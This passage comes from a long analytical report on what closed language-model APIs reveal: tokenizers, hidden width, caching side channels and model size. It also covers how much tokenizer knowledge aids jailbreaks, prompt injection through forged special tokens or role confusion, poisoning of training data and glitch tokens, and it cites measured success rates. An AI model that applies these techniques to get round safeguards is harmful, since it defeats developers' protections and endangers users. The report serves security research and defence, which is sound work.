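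The lack of a merge list hardly matters for predicting the length or price of a text. It matters more for inferring what the training text contained, because some methods depend on the order of the merges. The reconstructions also lack token IDs, which do not appear in counts or streamed text, but an attacker who can send only text to a model has little use for them.

The ctok developers measured accuracy against the counting endpoint, whose results Anthropic calls estimates. If the endpoint's count differs from the number of tokens the model actually receives for some texts, ctok will reproduce the endpoint's count. This doesn't matter to a customer predicting the endpoint's output, but an attacker who needs the model's exact input would have to confirm it another way.

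### Why billing by the token leaks information

Anthropic could close the free endpoint, but customers would still learn token counts from their bills. A company that charges by the token has to give customers some record of how many they used, and it usually reports the number with every reply. Land used billing data for this purpose before turning to the endpoint.

ctoc would have been cheap even if the counts had cost money. A message with a single letter counts as eight tokens, so suppose each of the 276,640 checks had used ten input tokens and one output token. At illustrative prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the total would be about $21. The measurements behind ctok would cost more because there are many more of them and some of the texts are long. If the 2.3 million texts for the new tokenizer averaged 100 tokens, they would cost about $1,200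 at the same prices. Paid messages would also use up the customer's ordinary rate limit, which might slow the work more than the price would.

A company could report usage less precisely, for example by rounding, but customers would then find it harder to check their bills. Even if it charged by the character, developers would still need to know whether a text fits within the model's input limit, which is measured in tokens. The experiment on GPT-2 shows that an attacker can recover a vocabulary from that limit alone, although this takes far more work than using exact counts.

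Streaming is easier to change. A service can send several tokens in each piece without affecting anyone's bill, and readers would only notice the text arriving slightly less evenly. This would hide the token boundaries that Rando and Tramèr saw, but not the counts that ctoc and ctok used.

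## Other model details that have leaked through APIs

The tokenizer is one of several internal details that outsiders have worked out by using closed models. Since 2024, researchers have measured the internal width of OpenAI models, inferred a model's type of architecture from its response times, and estimated models' sizes from the amount of knowledge in their answers.

### Hidden width from output scores

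A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, whose length is the model's hidden width. Wider models usually have more weights, so the width is a rough guide to a model's size. In 2024, two research teams independently measured this width from the log-probabilities in API replies.

The method relies on the model's final layer, which turns the list into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the width. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Meta's LLaMA models, which have widths of 4,096 to 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000. Each of the 32,000 scores is therefore a weighted sum of the same few thousand numbers.

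Suppose a toy model has a width of two and a vocabulary of five tokens. Its final layer takes the two hidden numbers, a and b, and computes the five scores as a, b, a + b, a − b and 2a.

| Prompt | Hidden numbers | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| First | a = 1, b = 0 | 1, 0, 1, 1, 2 |
| Second | a = 0, b = 1 | 0, 1, 1, −1, 0 |
| Third | a = 3, b = 2 | 3, 2, 5, 1, 6 |

The third set of scores is three times the first plus twice the second, and every later set will also be a combination of the first two, so someone who sees only the scores can conclude that the model has two hidden numbers. In a real model, new sets stop adding information after several thousand, although rounding errors make the exact cut-off harder to locate. Carlini's team tried this on six open models and came within one of the true width for five of them. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which effectively uses only 757 of its 768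 dimensions.

OpenAI's API returned only the five highest log-probabilities, not the full set. But it also had a setting called logit bias, which let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, and the two features together were enough to work out the rest. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tested five of its models:

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the final layer |
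|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the team not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. For ada and babbage, the team also recovered the weights of the final layer, up to an unknown mathematical transformation. They saw no obvious way to reach the other layers and no immediate practical use for the one they recovered.

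The second team's paper, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024), used nearly 6,000 sets of scores from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that such work costs under $1,000. It reported a measured width between 4,600 and 4,650 but guessed that the true figure was 4,096, because developers often choose powers of two and errors in the data would inflate the measurement. A forum post, *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs*, gave about even odds to 4,608 instead, a number that divides up efficiently on the Nvidia A100 chips then in common use. OpenAI has not published its figures for GPT-3.5, so neither guess has been confirmed.

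Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that one person could do the expensive part of this work and share the result with any number of people. Sharing lowers the cost per user, R/n, as it does with a tokenizer. But v seems close to zero for the width, because nobody has shown an attack that becomes much cheaper once the attacker knows the width.

### The companies' response

Carlini's team warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. The researchers don't specify the changes, but they suggest removing logit bias or refusing requests that combine it with log-probabilities, since the method is about ten times cheaper when both are available. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers no longer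 offer logit bias, and that they return a log-probability only for the token the model outputs.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, still returned between 5 and 20 log-probabilities for each token. They included those for all the available xAI models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and many open-weight models.

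Customers using newer OpenAI models reported in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* that GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 returned the chosen token's log-probability, at least with reasoning switched off. Requests for several alternative tokens often ended in a server error, though one user later got 20 from GPT-5.4. The tests don't cover GPT-6. The 2024 method needs logit bias as well as log-probabilities, so the prices in the table are historical.

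Ellis's team then tested what an attacker could still learn from a single log-probability per token. Across 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, their estimates of the width were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four models. The method typically needed between 100 billion and 1 trillion tokens per model, 12 to 190 times as many as the earlier approach. At an illustrative $1 per million tokens, that would cost $100,000 to $1 million. The API changes therefore replaced an exact measurement costing hundreds of dollars with a rough one costing hundreds of thousands. The team did not test a closed model, and more efficient methods may exist.

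### Response times and cached prompts

The same team also used response times to estimate how many layers a model has. For long prompts, processing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, the width and the square of the prompt's length. Someone who knows the width can estimate the number of layers from how quickly the time rises as prompts get longer. The estimate needed only about 10 million tokens. But even when the researchers supplied the correct width, their estimates of layers and total size were off by about 50% on average for models with at least 3 billion parameters, and by much more for smaller models. Response times also depend on a company's chips and software, which outsiders usually don't know, so the errors could be larger for a closed model.

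Prompt caching produces a clearer timing signal. Many services store their calculations for recent prompts and reuse them when a new prompt begins with the same text, so the reply starts sooner. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, looked for this difference at 17 providers in autumn 2024. They compared 250 response times for prompts that might benefit from a cache with 250 for prompts that could not. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache between customers. A test used up to 34 million tokens and cost between $1.69 and $8.44 for the chat models.

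OpenAI had not disclosed the architecture of text-embedding-3-small, a model that turns text into a list of numbers for uses such as search, but its response times revealed part of it. Gu and colleagues found that the model answered faster when a prompt had the same beginning as an earlier one but a different ending, which suggests that it was reusing stored calculations from the earlier prompt. A decoder can do this because its calculations for each token depend only on the tokens before it. In an encoder, they depend on the whole text, so changing the end of a prompt makes the stored calculations useless. Text-embedding-3-small must therefore be a decoder, assuming that it is a transformer, the standard design for language models.

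At least five providers made changes after the team contacted them, such as separating different customers' caches. But a leak one company has closed can reopen when another company resells its service. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found that all three kept each account's cache separate when customers connected directly. Fahey detected cache sharing at all three when two customers connected through OpenRouter, which by default used its own account with each provider. At Groq, every test prompt from a second customer drew on the first customer's cache, compared with 4.8% at OpenAI. The sharing disappeared when customers supplied their own provider accounts.

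### Estimates of a model's size

Other researchers have estimated how many parameters closed models have from their written answers alone. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reasoned that a model can't deduce an obscure fact, such as the founding year of a little-known museum, and has to store it in its weights, so a model that knows more such facts probably has more parameters. Li wrote 1,400 questions, dropped 89 as ambiguous or faulty, and used 93 open models of known size to measure how accuracy rises with size. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters.

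The estimates are imprecise because accuracy rises slowly with model size, so an error of five percentage points roughly doubles or halves the estimated size. GPT-4.1 answered 77.2% correctly, which corresponds to about 2.2 trillion parameters, with a 90% prediction interval from 677 billion to 6.9 trillion. Refusals also distort the estimates. Those for Claude Opus fell from about 1.3 trillion for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to the later models declining to answer more often, not to a smaller size.

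Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, more cautiously estimated only a minimum size. The test measured how often a model could supply the next word in passages from 37 famous texts, including *Hamlet* and the US Constitution. It used 123,000 prompts per model, with a few million input tokens and usually less than a million output tokens. Five million input tokens and one million output tokens would cost $50 at the illustrative prices of $5 and $25 per million used earlier.

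Nikolić checked the method on 16 open models that use only some of their parameters for each token, as many large models do. Every minimum was below the true size, ranging from 11% to 86% of it. The minimum for GPT-4.1 was 111 billion parameters, about a twentieth of Li's central estimate. The two results are compatible, since a minimum can be far below the true size, but together they leave a range from about 100 billion to several trillion parameters. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size, so outsiders can't check either figure.

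### Identifying Pony Alpha from its token counts

Token counts can also reveal who made a model. On 6 February 2026, a model called Pony Alpha appeared on OpenRouter without its developer's name. In the blog post *Identifying Pony Alpha* (2026), a user compared the model's token counts for 17 short texts with those from four public tokenizers. The tokenizer of GLM-4, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, gave the same count for 16 of the texts. The tokenizers of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 matched on 11, 10 and 10.

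The evidence was stronger than those totals make it seem, because six of the 17 texts had the same token count under all four tokenizers and so couldn't distinguish between them. GLM-4 matched ten of the other 11 texts, and no other candidate matched more than five. The one text GLM-4 didn't match was a string of emoji, and the blogger took this mismatch as a sign that Zhipu had slightly updated its tokenizer.

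The blogger guessed that Pony Alpha was GLM-5, which people were expecting that month. Token counts alone could not show which new GLM model it was, because another would probably have used the same tokenizer. Zhipu confirmed the guess on 12 February, according to GMT8 Press' *Wisepilot open-sourced GLM-5, confirming its previous anonymous appearance on OpenRouter* (2026).

The same thing happened in August 2026 with another anonymous model, Ox Alpha. TinyFish's *221000 developers sent their code to a model* reports that all 30 tokenizer comparisons matched Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and that an error code and a software error report also pointed to Zhipu. Zhipu then confirmed that the model was a new GLM, according to The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu*.

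These identifications were easy because Zhipu's earlier tokenizers were public, but secrecy would not necessarily have prevented them. For example, someone could recognise an anonymous Claude model by comparing its token counts with those from Anthropic's free counting endpoint.

### Which leaks a company can close

| Detail | Signal | Would a small API change close the leak? | What the method needs to know about the vocabulary |
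|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hidden width | Log-probabilities and logit bias | Yes | Several thousand tokens |
| Approximate hidden width | One log-probability per token | Yes, by removing log-probabilities | Nothing in advance |
| Number of layers | Response times | No | Nothing |
| Decoder or encoder | Faster replies from a cache | Yes, by disabling or disguising caching | Nothing specific to the model |
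| Total size | Answers to questions | No | Nothing |
| Tokenizer family | Token counts | No, if the company bills by the token | Counts from candidate tokenizers |

Every effective fix takes something away from customers. Developers use log-probabilities to judge how confident a model is, and logit bias to keep unwanted words out of its output. Separate caches for each customer protect customers from one another with little downside, but they don't hide the architecture, because a customer can run the test within a single account. To hide it, the company would have to stop caching or delay the faster replies, which would slow the service. No API setting can hide how much a model knows. Training the model to refuse more questions would lower the size estimates but also make the model less useful.

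Tokenizer reconstructions are more accurate than what the other leaks that remain open reveal. The ctok reconstruction matches Claude's token counts almost perfectly, while current estimates of width, number of layers and size are off by anywhere from about a quarter to a factor of three or more.

A secret vocabulary would mainly have hindered the 2024 width measurements. To use logit bias, a customer has to specify which tokens to adjust, and the method needs scores for more tokens than the model's width. OpenAI's published tokenizers listed those tokens. Without that list, the researchers would first have had to identify several thousand tokens, although an API that returns log-probabilities also reveals part of the vocabulary by showing which tokens they belong to. The method from Ellis's team collects tokens from the model's output and uses the vocabulary's size only to estimate the total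 number of parameters. The team says the vocabulary's size typically accounts for less than 2% of that estimate.

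## Attacks on a model's behaviour and what they need to know

Most attackers care more about what they can make a closed model do than about its design. Some want it to answer requests it should refuse. Others hide commands in a web page for the model to read, or try to make it produce nonsense. The value of knowing the tokenizer, v, differs widely between these attacks.

| Attack | Is the tokenizer needed? | Part that would be useful | What else the attacker needs |
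|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-language jailbreak | No | None | Ordinary access |
| Imitating another speaker's style | No | None | A place to put text that the model will read |
| Text optimised on open models | Helpful at most | How a few strings split | Open models and computing power |
| Imitating special tokens | Helpful | Special tokens and message template | For full effect, a service that converts typed markers into real special tokens |
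| Exploiting a mismatched filter | Helpful | How a few strings split | A filter whose tokenizer differs from the model's |
| Unusual token splits | Required | Vocabulary and token IDs | An interface that accepts tokens |
| Specially crafted training data | Required by the published method | The whole tokenizer | A way into the training data and a model to experiment on |
| Glitch tokens | Required | Rare tokens in the vocabulary | A model whose developer has not fixed them |

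### Attacks that do not need the tokenizer

Many jailbreaks use plain language. The attacker needs access to the model and time to try different wordings, and learns from the replies which ones work.

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public API. In one test, it replayed conversations that people had written to make OpenAI's own models break a developer's instructions. The Claude models did well, but repeated pressure from the user could still make both break the instructions. The testers had developed these conversations on models with a different tokenizer, so the attacks can't have relied on knowledge of Claude's.

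The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has studied more than 30 advanced systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. AISI found universal jailbreaks, which override safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. The jailbreaks were not necessarily in plain language, and AISI works with developers, so its experts may have had better access than an ordinary attacker. But whatever the companies kept secret, including any secret tokenizers, did not prevent these jailbreaks.

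Prompt injection plants instructions in text the model is only supposed to process, such as a web page. To prevent it, services mark who wrote each part of a conversation, and developers train models to give a web page less authority than the user. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models identify the speaker largely by the style of the text. They trained classifiers on models' internal activity, using identical text with different role markers so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied the classifiers to a conversation with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b.

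When the markers were correct, the classifiers gave the passages of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% when the researchers removed all the markers, and 85% when they used markers that attributed the passages to the user. In 1,000 attempted attacks on AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), the success rate rose with this kind of confusion, from 2% where the confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. To imitate a style, an attacker needs examples of it, which ordinary use often provides, but doesn't need the tokenizer.

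### Attacks where the tokenizer may help

Some attackers use a program to search for text that makes an open model comply, then try that text on a closed model. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) found in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* that text optimised on open models has worked on closed models with different vocabularies. An attacker can therefore succeed without matching the closed model's tokenizer. Knowing the tokenizer might still help, because text may lose its effect when it is split differently, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much. Even then, the attacker would need to know only how a few strings are split, not the whole vocabulary.

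The tokenizer matters more for attacks that imitate special tokens. In August 2024, Willison quoted Andrej Karpathy comparing these attacks to SQL injection, in which a database treats a visitor's text as a command. According to a comment in the code of OpenAI's tiktoken, in a copy hosted by GeneNetwork, people can use special tokens to trick a model. By default, the library reports an error if ordinary text contains them.

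An exact imitation of a marker works only if the attacker knows its spelling and the service converts the typed characters into the real special token. The company controls this conversion because it runs the tokenizer on its own servers, and it can split the characters into ordinary tokens instead. The model then receives the same text without the token it learned to treat as a boundary.

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how much real special tokens help an attack in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*. They gave open models a tool result containing a forged change of speaker, followed by an instruction to use a tool of the attacker's choice. They compared two versions with the same text and number of tokens, but only one contained the real tokens. In one set of tests on Llama 3.1, the attack succeeded 98% of the time with the real tokens and 40% without them. Across two types of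 attack, the difference was 39 to 66 percentage points for three of the four model families.

For the fourth model, Qwen3-8B, the difference was at most 8 points. It could usually recognise the forged turn from its text by reasoning, and the difference grew to 50 points when the researchers switched reasoning off. An earlier study by Deng and colleagues found no effect in Qwen3-8B. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to the study's measure, a probability already so close to 100% that it could hardly show a difference.

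Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, separated the effect of the real token from the effect of text that only looks like one. The table shows how often an injected instruction succeeded. The first column of results averages five open models whose system message (the developer's instructions to the model) described only the task. The other two columns are for models whose system message also told them to treat the user's text as data.

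| How the injected instruction begins | Five models, task only | Llama-3.1-8B, with defence | Ministral-3-8B, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marker | 62.5% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact marker text, split into ordinary tokens | 92.8% | 50.0% | 23.3% |
| Exact marker text, converted into special tokens | 99.9% | 98.3% | 99.0% |

When the system message described only the task, most of the advantage came from the marker's appearance, and misspelled copies did as well as the exact text. The real special tokens mattered much more when the message also included the defence. Among other models, the defence stopped nearly every attack on Gemma-4-31B but none on gpt-oss-20b.

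These rates give a rough idea of v. If each attempt took the same effort and succeeded independently of the others, the expected number of attempts would be one divided by the success rate. Against Llama with the defence, an attacker would need about one attempt with real special tokens, two with the marker text alone and 24 with no marker. Keeping the markers secret could therefore considerably increase the effort needed by someone who can't guess what they look like.

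Guessing the message template seems to work better against some models than others. *ChatInject* (2025) reports that attacks on an open model generally work better when they imitate its exact template than when they use another model's. It also reports that templates from open models worked against closed models whose own templates are private.

A company can get much of the same protection by splitting typed markers into ordinary tokens, which helps even if everybody knows the markers. This defence is also incomplete. When Zhan and colleagues simulated an attacker who searched for substitutes, the best substitute brought the attack's success rate to within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the rate without the defence.

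Yang and colleagues checked 256 tokenizers for open chat models, and all of them converted typed markers into special tokens by default. Even with the option developers usually recommend to prevent this, 56.6% still converted at least one marker, often one for tool use or reasoning. There seems to be no comparable survey of closed services, so it is unclear how many depend on attackers not knowing the markers.

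Secret markers can also leak. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) reports that Mistral's "large" API model occasionally wrote special tokens in its replies. In any case, a company can hide its markers and still publish the rest of the tokenizer.

A service that screens text with a separate filter has a different weakness. The filter may be a smaller model with its own tokenizer, so it can split a text differently and miss something that the main model can interpret. Zhan and colleagues cite *TokenBreak*, by Schulz and colleagues, as an attack that manipulates how a filter splits text. The filter's tokenizer is probably more useful for such an attack than the main model's, and publishing one does not reveal the other unless they are the same. An attacker who can see which texts the filter blocks may also be able to succeed by trial and error, without either tokenizer.

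### Attacks that need the tokenizer

The same text can usually be split into tokens in several ways. In the toy example with seven tokens, "then" can be split in five ways: t+h+e+n, th+e+n, t+he+n, t+h+en and th+en. The tokenizer always produces th+en, and the model is trained mostly on such standard splits. According to Zhan and colleagues, Geh and colleagues showed in 2025 that unusual splits of the same text can evade a model's safety training. Models can often still process such text correctly. Zhan and colleagues cite another experiment in which Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its performance when researchers split its input at random.

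This attack requires the vocabulary, the token IDs and an interface that accepts tokens. A service that accepts only text runs its own tokenizer and produces the standard split, however much the attacker knows. Publishing the tokenizer therefore doesn't help this attacker against an ordinary chat service. Secrecy could be an obstacle on an interface that accepts tokens, since the public reconstructions of Claude's tokenizer have no token IDs, but a company that offers such an interface has to tell customers which IDs to send.

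Poisoning means planting text in a model's training data to change what it learns. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) studied a form of poisoning in which the planted text doesn't contain the behaviour it teaches. They intended it to help dataset owners detect whether a model had been trained on their data. The model learns a secret response to a secret prompt, and the owner later checks for that response. In tests on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, planted text making up less than 0.005% of the training tokens was enough.

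Bouaziz and colleagues assume that the attacker who plants the text knows the model's tokenizer and architecture, and note in support that OpenAI has published some of its tokenizers. They found that text crafted on a model of one size also worked on models of other sizes. They did not test a different tokenizer, and they warn that if the method doesn't work across tokenizers, the attacker would need one identical to the model's. A reconstructed tokenizer that matches token counts but gets some boundaries wrong might not be enough.

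The poisoner also has to plant the text before training begins, so the tokenizer that matters is the one a future model will use. A published tokenizer helps only if the company uses it again. OpenAI kept o200k_base for several generations, so a poisoner who assumed it would be reused would often have been right. But the tokenizer changed with Claude Opus 4.7, so anyone who had prepared text for the previous one would have been wrong.

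Even so, keeping the tokenizer secret protects only against poisoning with crafted text. Bouaziz and colleagues found that putting the secret prompt and response directly into the training data taught the model more effectively, and this doesn't require the tokenizer. A standard quality filter also classed all of the crafted text as low quality, although such text is meant to be harder to notice. Unless someone develops a stealthier version, a poisoner gains little from knowing the tokenizer.

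### Glitch tokens as the best case for secrecy

A glitch token is one that the model rarely saw in training and therefore handles erratically. Glitch tokens can arise because developers usually train the tokenizer separately from the model, on a smaller sample of text. If a username is common in that sample but almost absent from the model's training data, it gets its own token but the model learns little about it. Byte-pair encoding can also produce glitch tokens, because when it joins two pieces into a longer token, it keeps the shorter ones in the vocabulary even if they hardly ever appear by themselves.

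Land and Bartolo found glitch tokens in every open model they tested, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. They used the models' weights to identify likely candidates, then checked whether the models could produce them. They didn't have the weights of closed models, so they used what was known about the tokenizers to choose candidates and tested whether the models could repeat them.

OpenAI's published tokenizers made it easy to search for glitch tokens. All of its models older than GPT-4o mishandled many of the candidate tokens, replying with invented text or repeating themselves. GPT-4o had a new tokenizer, but OpenAI published that too, and the same kind of analysis found new glitch tokens.

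Some candidate glitch tokens from Claude 2's published tokenizer caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none worked on the Claude 3 models, which had a new, unpublished tokenizer. After OpenAI and Anthropic both changed tokenizers, Land and Bartolo could find new glitch tokens in OpenAI's models but had only an outdated list for Anthropic's. This is the best public evidence that withholding a tokenizer hinders an attack.

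However, the researchers tested Claude 3 only with candidates from the old tokenizer. The result shows that changing the tokenizer made the old list useless, but does not establish whether Claude 3 had glitch tokens or how hard they would have been to find with a reconstructed tokenizer.

The reconstructions of Claude's tokenizer have improved a great deal since then, but they are probably weakest on glitch tokens. Their developers relied on other companies' vocabularies and a large collection of texts, and could easily have missed any token that appears in neither. The recovery cost, R, may therefore be much higher for glitch tokens than for the vocabulary as a whole, which is a point in favour of secrecy.

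Keeping a tokenizer secret protects a company less if its closed models share that tokenizer with open ones. Land and Bartolo found that Mistral's "medium" model, which may derive from Llama 2, could not repeat strings that are typically glitch tokens in Llama 2. The "large" model failed on typical glitch tokens from Mistral's own open models.

How much an attacker gains from a glitch token depends on the goal. Land and Bartolo mention earlier work suggesting that such tokens could help bypass safeguards, but their own tests on closed models only showed malfunctions. Someone who wants forbidden answers can use a plain-language jailbreak instead, so they probably gain little from a glitch token. The gain could be larger for someone who wants to disrupt an application, for example by placing a glitch token in a document that an AI agent will read. Even then, the damage may be limited to garbled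 output.

The company can also remove this weakness, so keeping the tokenizer secret mainly protects companies that have not done so. Because it has the model's weights, the company can find glitch tokens more reliably than any outsider, and then retrain the model on them or block them in the input. A smaller vocabulary probably helps too, since Land and Bartolo name large vocabularies as one cause of glitch tokens. If 0.1% to 1% of the 15,283 pieces that ctok lists for Opus 4.7 were glitch tokens, the company would have only about 15 to 150 to fix.

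### Comparing companies with public and secret tokenizers

If keeping a tokenizer secret protected a model well, that model should be harder to attack than an otherwise similar one with a public tokenizer. No published study appears to have isolated this effect.

The 2025 exercise comes closest, because OpenAI's tokenizers were public and Claude 4's was not. The Claude models were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. They were slightly better than o3, and much better than OpenAI's other models, at following a developer's instructions over a user's contradictory ones. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly on a test of whether they would reveal a password. The tests did not depend on knowing a tokenizer, so these mixed results are not evidence against secrecy.

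OpenAI also warned that the comparison was not like for like. Both companies had relaxed some of the safeguards outside their models that real attackers would have faced. OpenAI was more familiar with its own models, and the conversations with conflicting instructions may have favoured Claude because they came from people who had been looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's models. In one jailbreak test, Claude did about as well as o3 once OpenAI accounted for grading errors.

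Differences in safeguards would complicate any such comparison. AISI found that, for certain kinds of request, one of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. With variation that large, a comparison of a handful of companies could not detect a 10% increase in costs like the one in the earlier invented example.

Comparing one company's models over time has the same weakness. Between Claude 2 and Claude 3, for example, Anthropic changed the model and its training as well as what it disclosed.

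A controlled experiment could avoid these problems. A company would assign testers at random to two groups, ask both to attack the same model under the same safeguards, and give only one group the tokenizer. The difference in the time and money the two groups needed would be a direct estimate of v. Of the three companies compared earlier, Anthropic is in the best position to run this experiment, because testers can already download tokenizers for most of OpenAI's and Google's models.

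## What a tokenizer reveals about training data

Publishing a tokenizer gives outsiders evidence about the text its developer collected. AI companies rarely describe that text in detail, and unofficial reconstructions of their tokenizers lack some of the evidence. Official publication could therefore help outsiders study training data more than it helps with most attacks on a model's behaviour.

### Reddit usernames in GPT-2's vocabulary

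Byte-pair encoding creates tokens for strings that are frequent in the developer's sample of text, even if they are rare everywhere else. For example, a few tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary are usernames from the discussion site Reddit, including "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "TheNitromeFan". Commenters on the blog post *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation* (2023) traced these names to r/counting, a Reddit forum where people count upwards one number at a time. Its most active members have posted tens or hundreds of thousands of numbers.

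According to Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* (2023), the Reddit user davidjl123 had 163,477 posts on the subreddit r/counting. GPT-4's vocabulary contains this name without its digits, as "davidjl", probably because OpenAI's split pattern separates letters from digits before any merges.

A follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp III glitch token archaeology* (2023), traced other odd tokens to log files from the games Minecraft and Kerbal Space Program, the code of an online shop's page for a dress, and the characters of a Japanese mobile game. These sources are all public, but an outsider without the vocabulary would have had little reason to think OpenAI's sample contained them.

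GPT-2's token IDs also follow the order in which training created the tokens, which gives further clues about where they came from. The investigators could not find the string "assetsadobe" anywhere online. A later post, *A new class of glitch tokens BPE subtoken artifacts BSA*, notes that the token's ID, 41382, is almost next to that of "natureconservancy", 41380. The post concludes that both tokens came from copies of pages on nature.org, a conservation group's website.

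### Estimating the mixture of training text

The order of the merges is informative because each merge joins the pair that was most frequent at that point in training. Suppose a developer trains a tokenizer on a mixture of English and computer code, and an outsider wants to know the share of code, x. The outsider takes separate samples of English and code and counts three pairs in each. The numbers here are invented:

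| Pair | Per 1,000 pairs of English | Per 1,000 pairs of code |
|---|---|---|
| t + h | 20 | 5 |
| semicolon + line break | 0 | 15 |
| i + n | 10 | 5 |

If the merge list has these pairs in the order shown, t + h must have been at least as common in the mixture as the semicolon pair, which in turn must have been at least as common as i + n:

20(1 − x) + 5x ≥ 15x, so x ≤ 2/3

15x ≥ 10(1 − x) + 5x, so x ≥ 1/2

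Code therefore made up between half and two-thirds of the text. An unordered list of the same three tokens would not give either limit.

In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied this reasoning to as many as 30,000 merges at a time. An outsider's samples never match the developer's text exactly, so their program looks for the proportions that best fit the whole list of merges. It ran on ordinary processors and took up to a day for a commercial tokenizer.

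They tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures, 100 for each type of mixture. They also tried two simpler estimates. One used only the number of tokens the tokenizer uses for each kind of text, and the other sorted the vocabulary's tokens by the kind of text where they are most common. The table shows the average results for mixtures of five categories, converted into typical errors in percentage points.

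| Information used | Human languages | Programming languages | Kinds of source, such as books or web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random guess) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Token counts | 10 | 5 | 14 |
| Unordered vocabulary | 9 | 11 | 15 |
| Merge list | 0.02 | 0.06 | 1.3 |

The errors in the last row are so small partly because the outsider's samples came from the same collections as the training text. When Hayase and colleagues used Wikipedia articles to estimate a mixture of ten languages for tokenizers trained on general web pages, the typical error rose from about 0.015 to 1.7 percentage points. The method was also less accurate for tokenizers that start from characters instead of bytes, as Gemma's does, with an error of about 0.9 points. Estimates for commercial tokenizers probably have errors of at least this size, because nobody outside the company has a sample of the training text.

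"Data Mixture Inference" estimates that 39% of the training text for GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, compared with 3.2% for GPT-3.5's, and that 62.6% of the text for GPT-3.5's was code. The merge of a semicolon and a line break, a common pair in code, comes 25th in GPT-3.5's merge list and 52nd in GPT-4o's, which also suggests that GPT-3.5's tokenizer was trained on a larger share of code. The training text for the published tokenizer of Claude 1 and 2 seems to have been 57.5% code and only 3.7% text in languages other than English.

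Meta made Llama 3's tokenizer by adding 27,744 merges to GPT-3.5's 100,000. Hayase and colleagues analysed only the added merges and estimated that the text they were learned from was 48.5% non-English and 30.2% code.

No company has confirmed these figures, but some of them match what companies have disclosed. For instance, the five most common languages in the estimate for Mistral's first tokenizer were the five that Mistral says its models handle.

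### Testing whether a developer used a particular website

Rights holders usually care less about overall proportions than about whether a company used their own text. Tong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, studied whether a tokenizer can help answer this. They took 1.7 million web pages from 4,133 websites in C4, a public collection of web text, and trained tokenizers on a random half of the websites. They tried to infer from each tokenizer which websites it was trained on.

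Their most accurate method trains 96 comparison tokenizers, some on data that includes the website being tested and some on data that doesn't, and checks which unusual tokens they share with the target tokenizer. Training the 96 tokenizers took a little over two hours, and testing all 4,133 websites took up to about three and a half hours more.

In October 2026, Jain, Upman and Gowda improved on this result in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, using 8 to 20 comparison tokenizers. They explain the signal with a simple model in which a string becomes a token only if it occurs often enough in the training text. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 occurrences. A string that appears a million times on other websites becomes a token whether or not the developer includes a particular site. But a string that appears 950 times elsewhere and 80 times on that site becomes a token only if the developer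 includes the site. Rare tokens that a website uses often are therefore the best evidence that the developer trained on it.

The table compares the two studies. AUC is the probability that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen website from the training text than to one from outside it, so guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The last two columns show how many of the websites in the training text each method finds when it wrongly flags 1% of the others.

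| Vocabulary size | AUC, Tong and colleagues | AUC, Jain and colleagues | Found, Tong and colleagues | Found, Jain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 0.693 | 0.750 | 26.8% | 23.5% |
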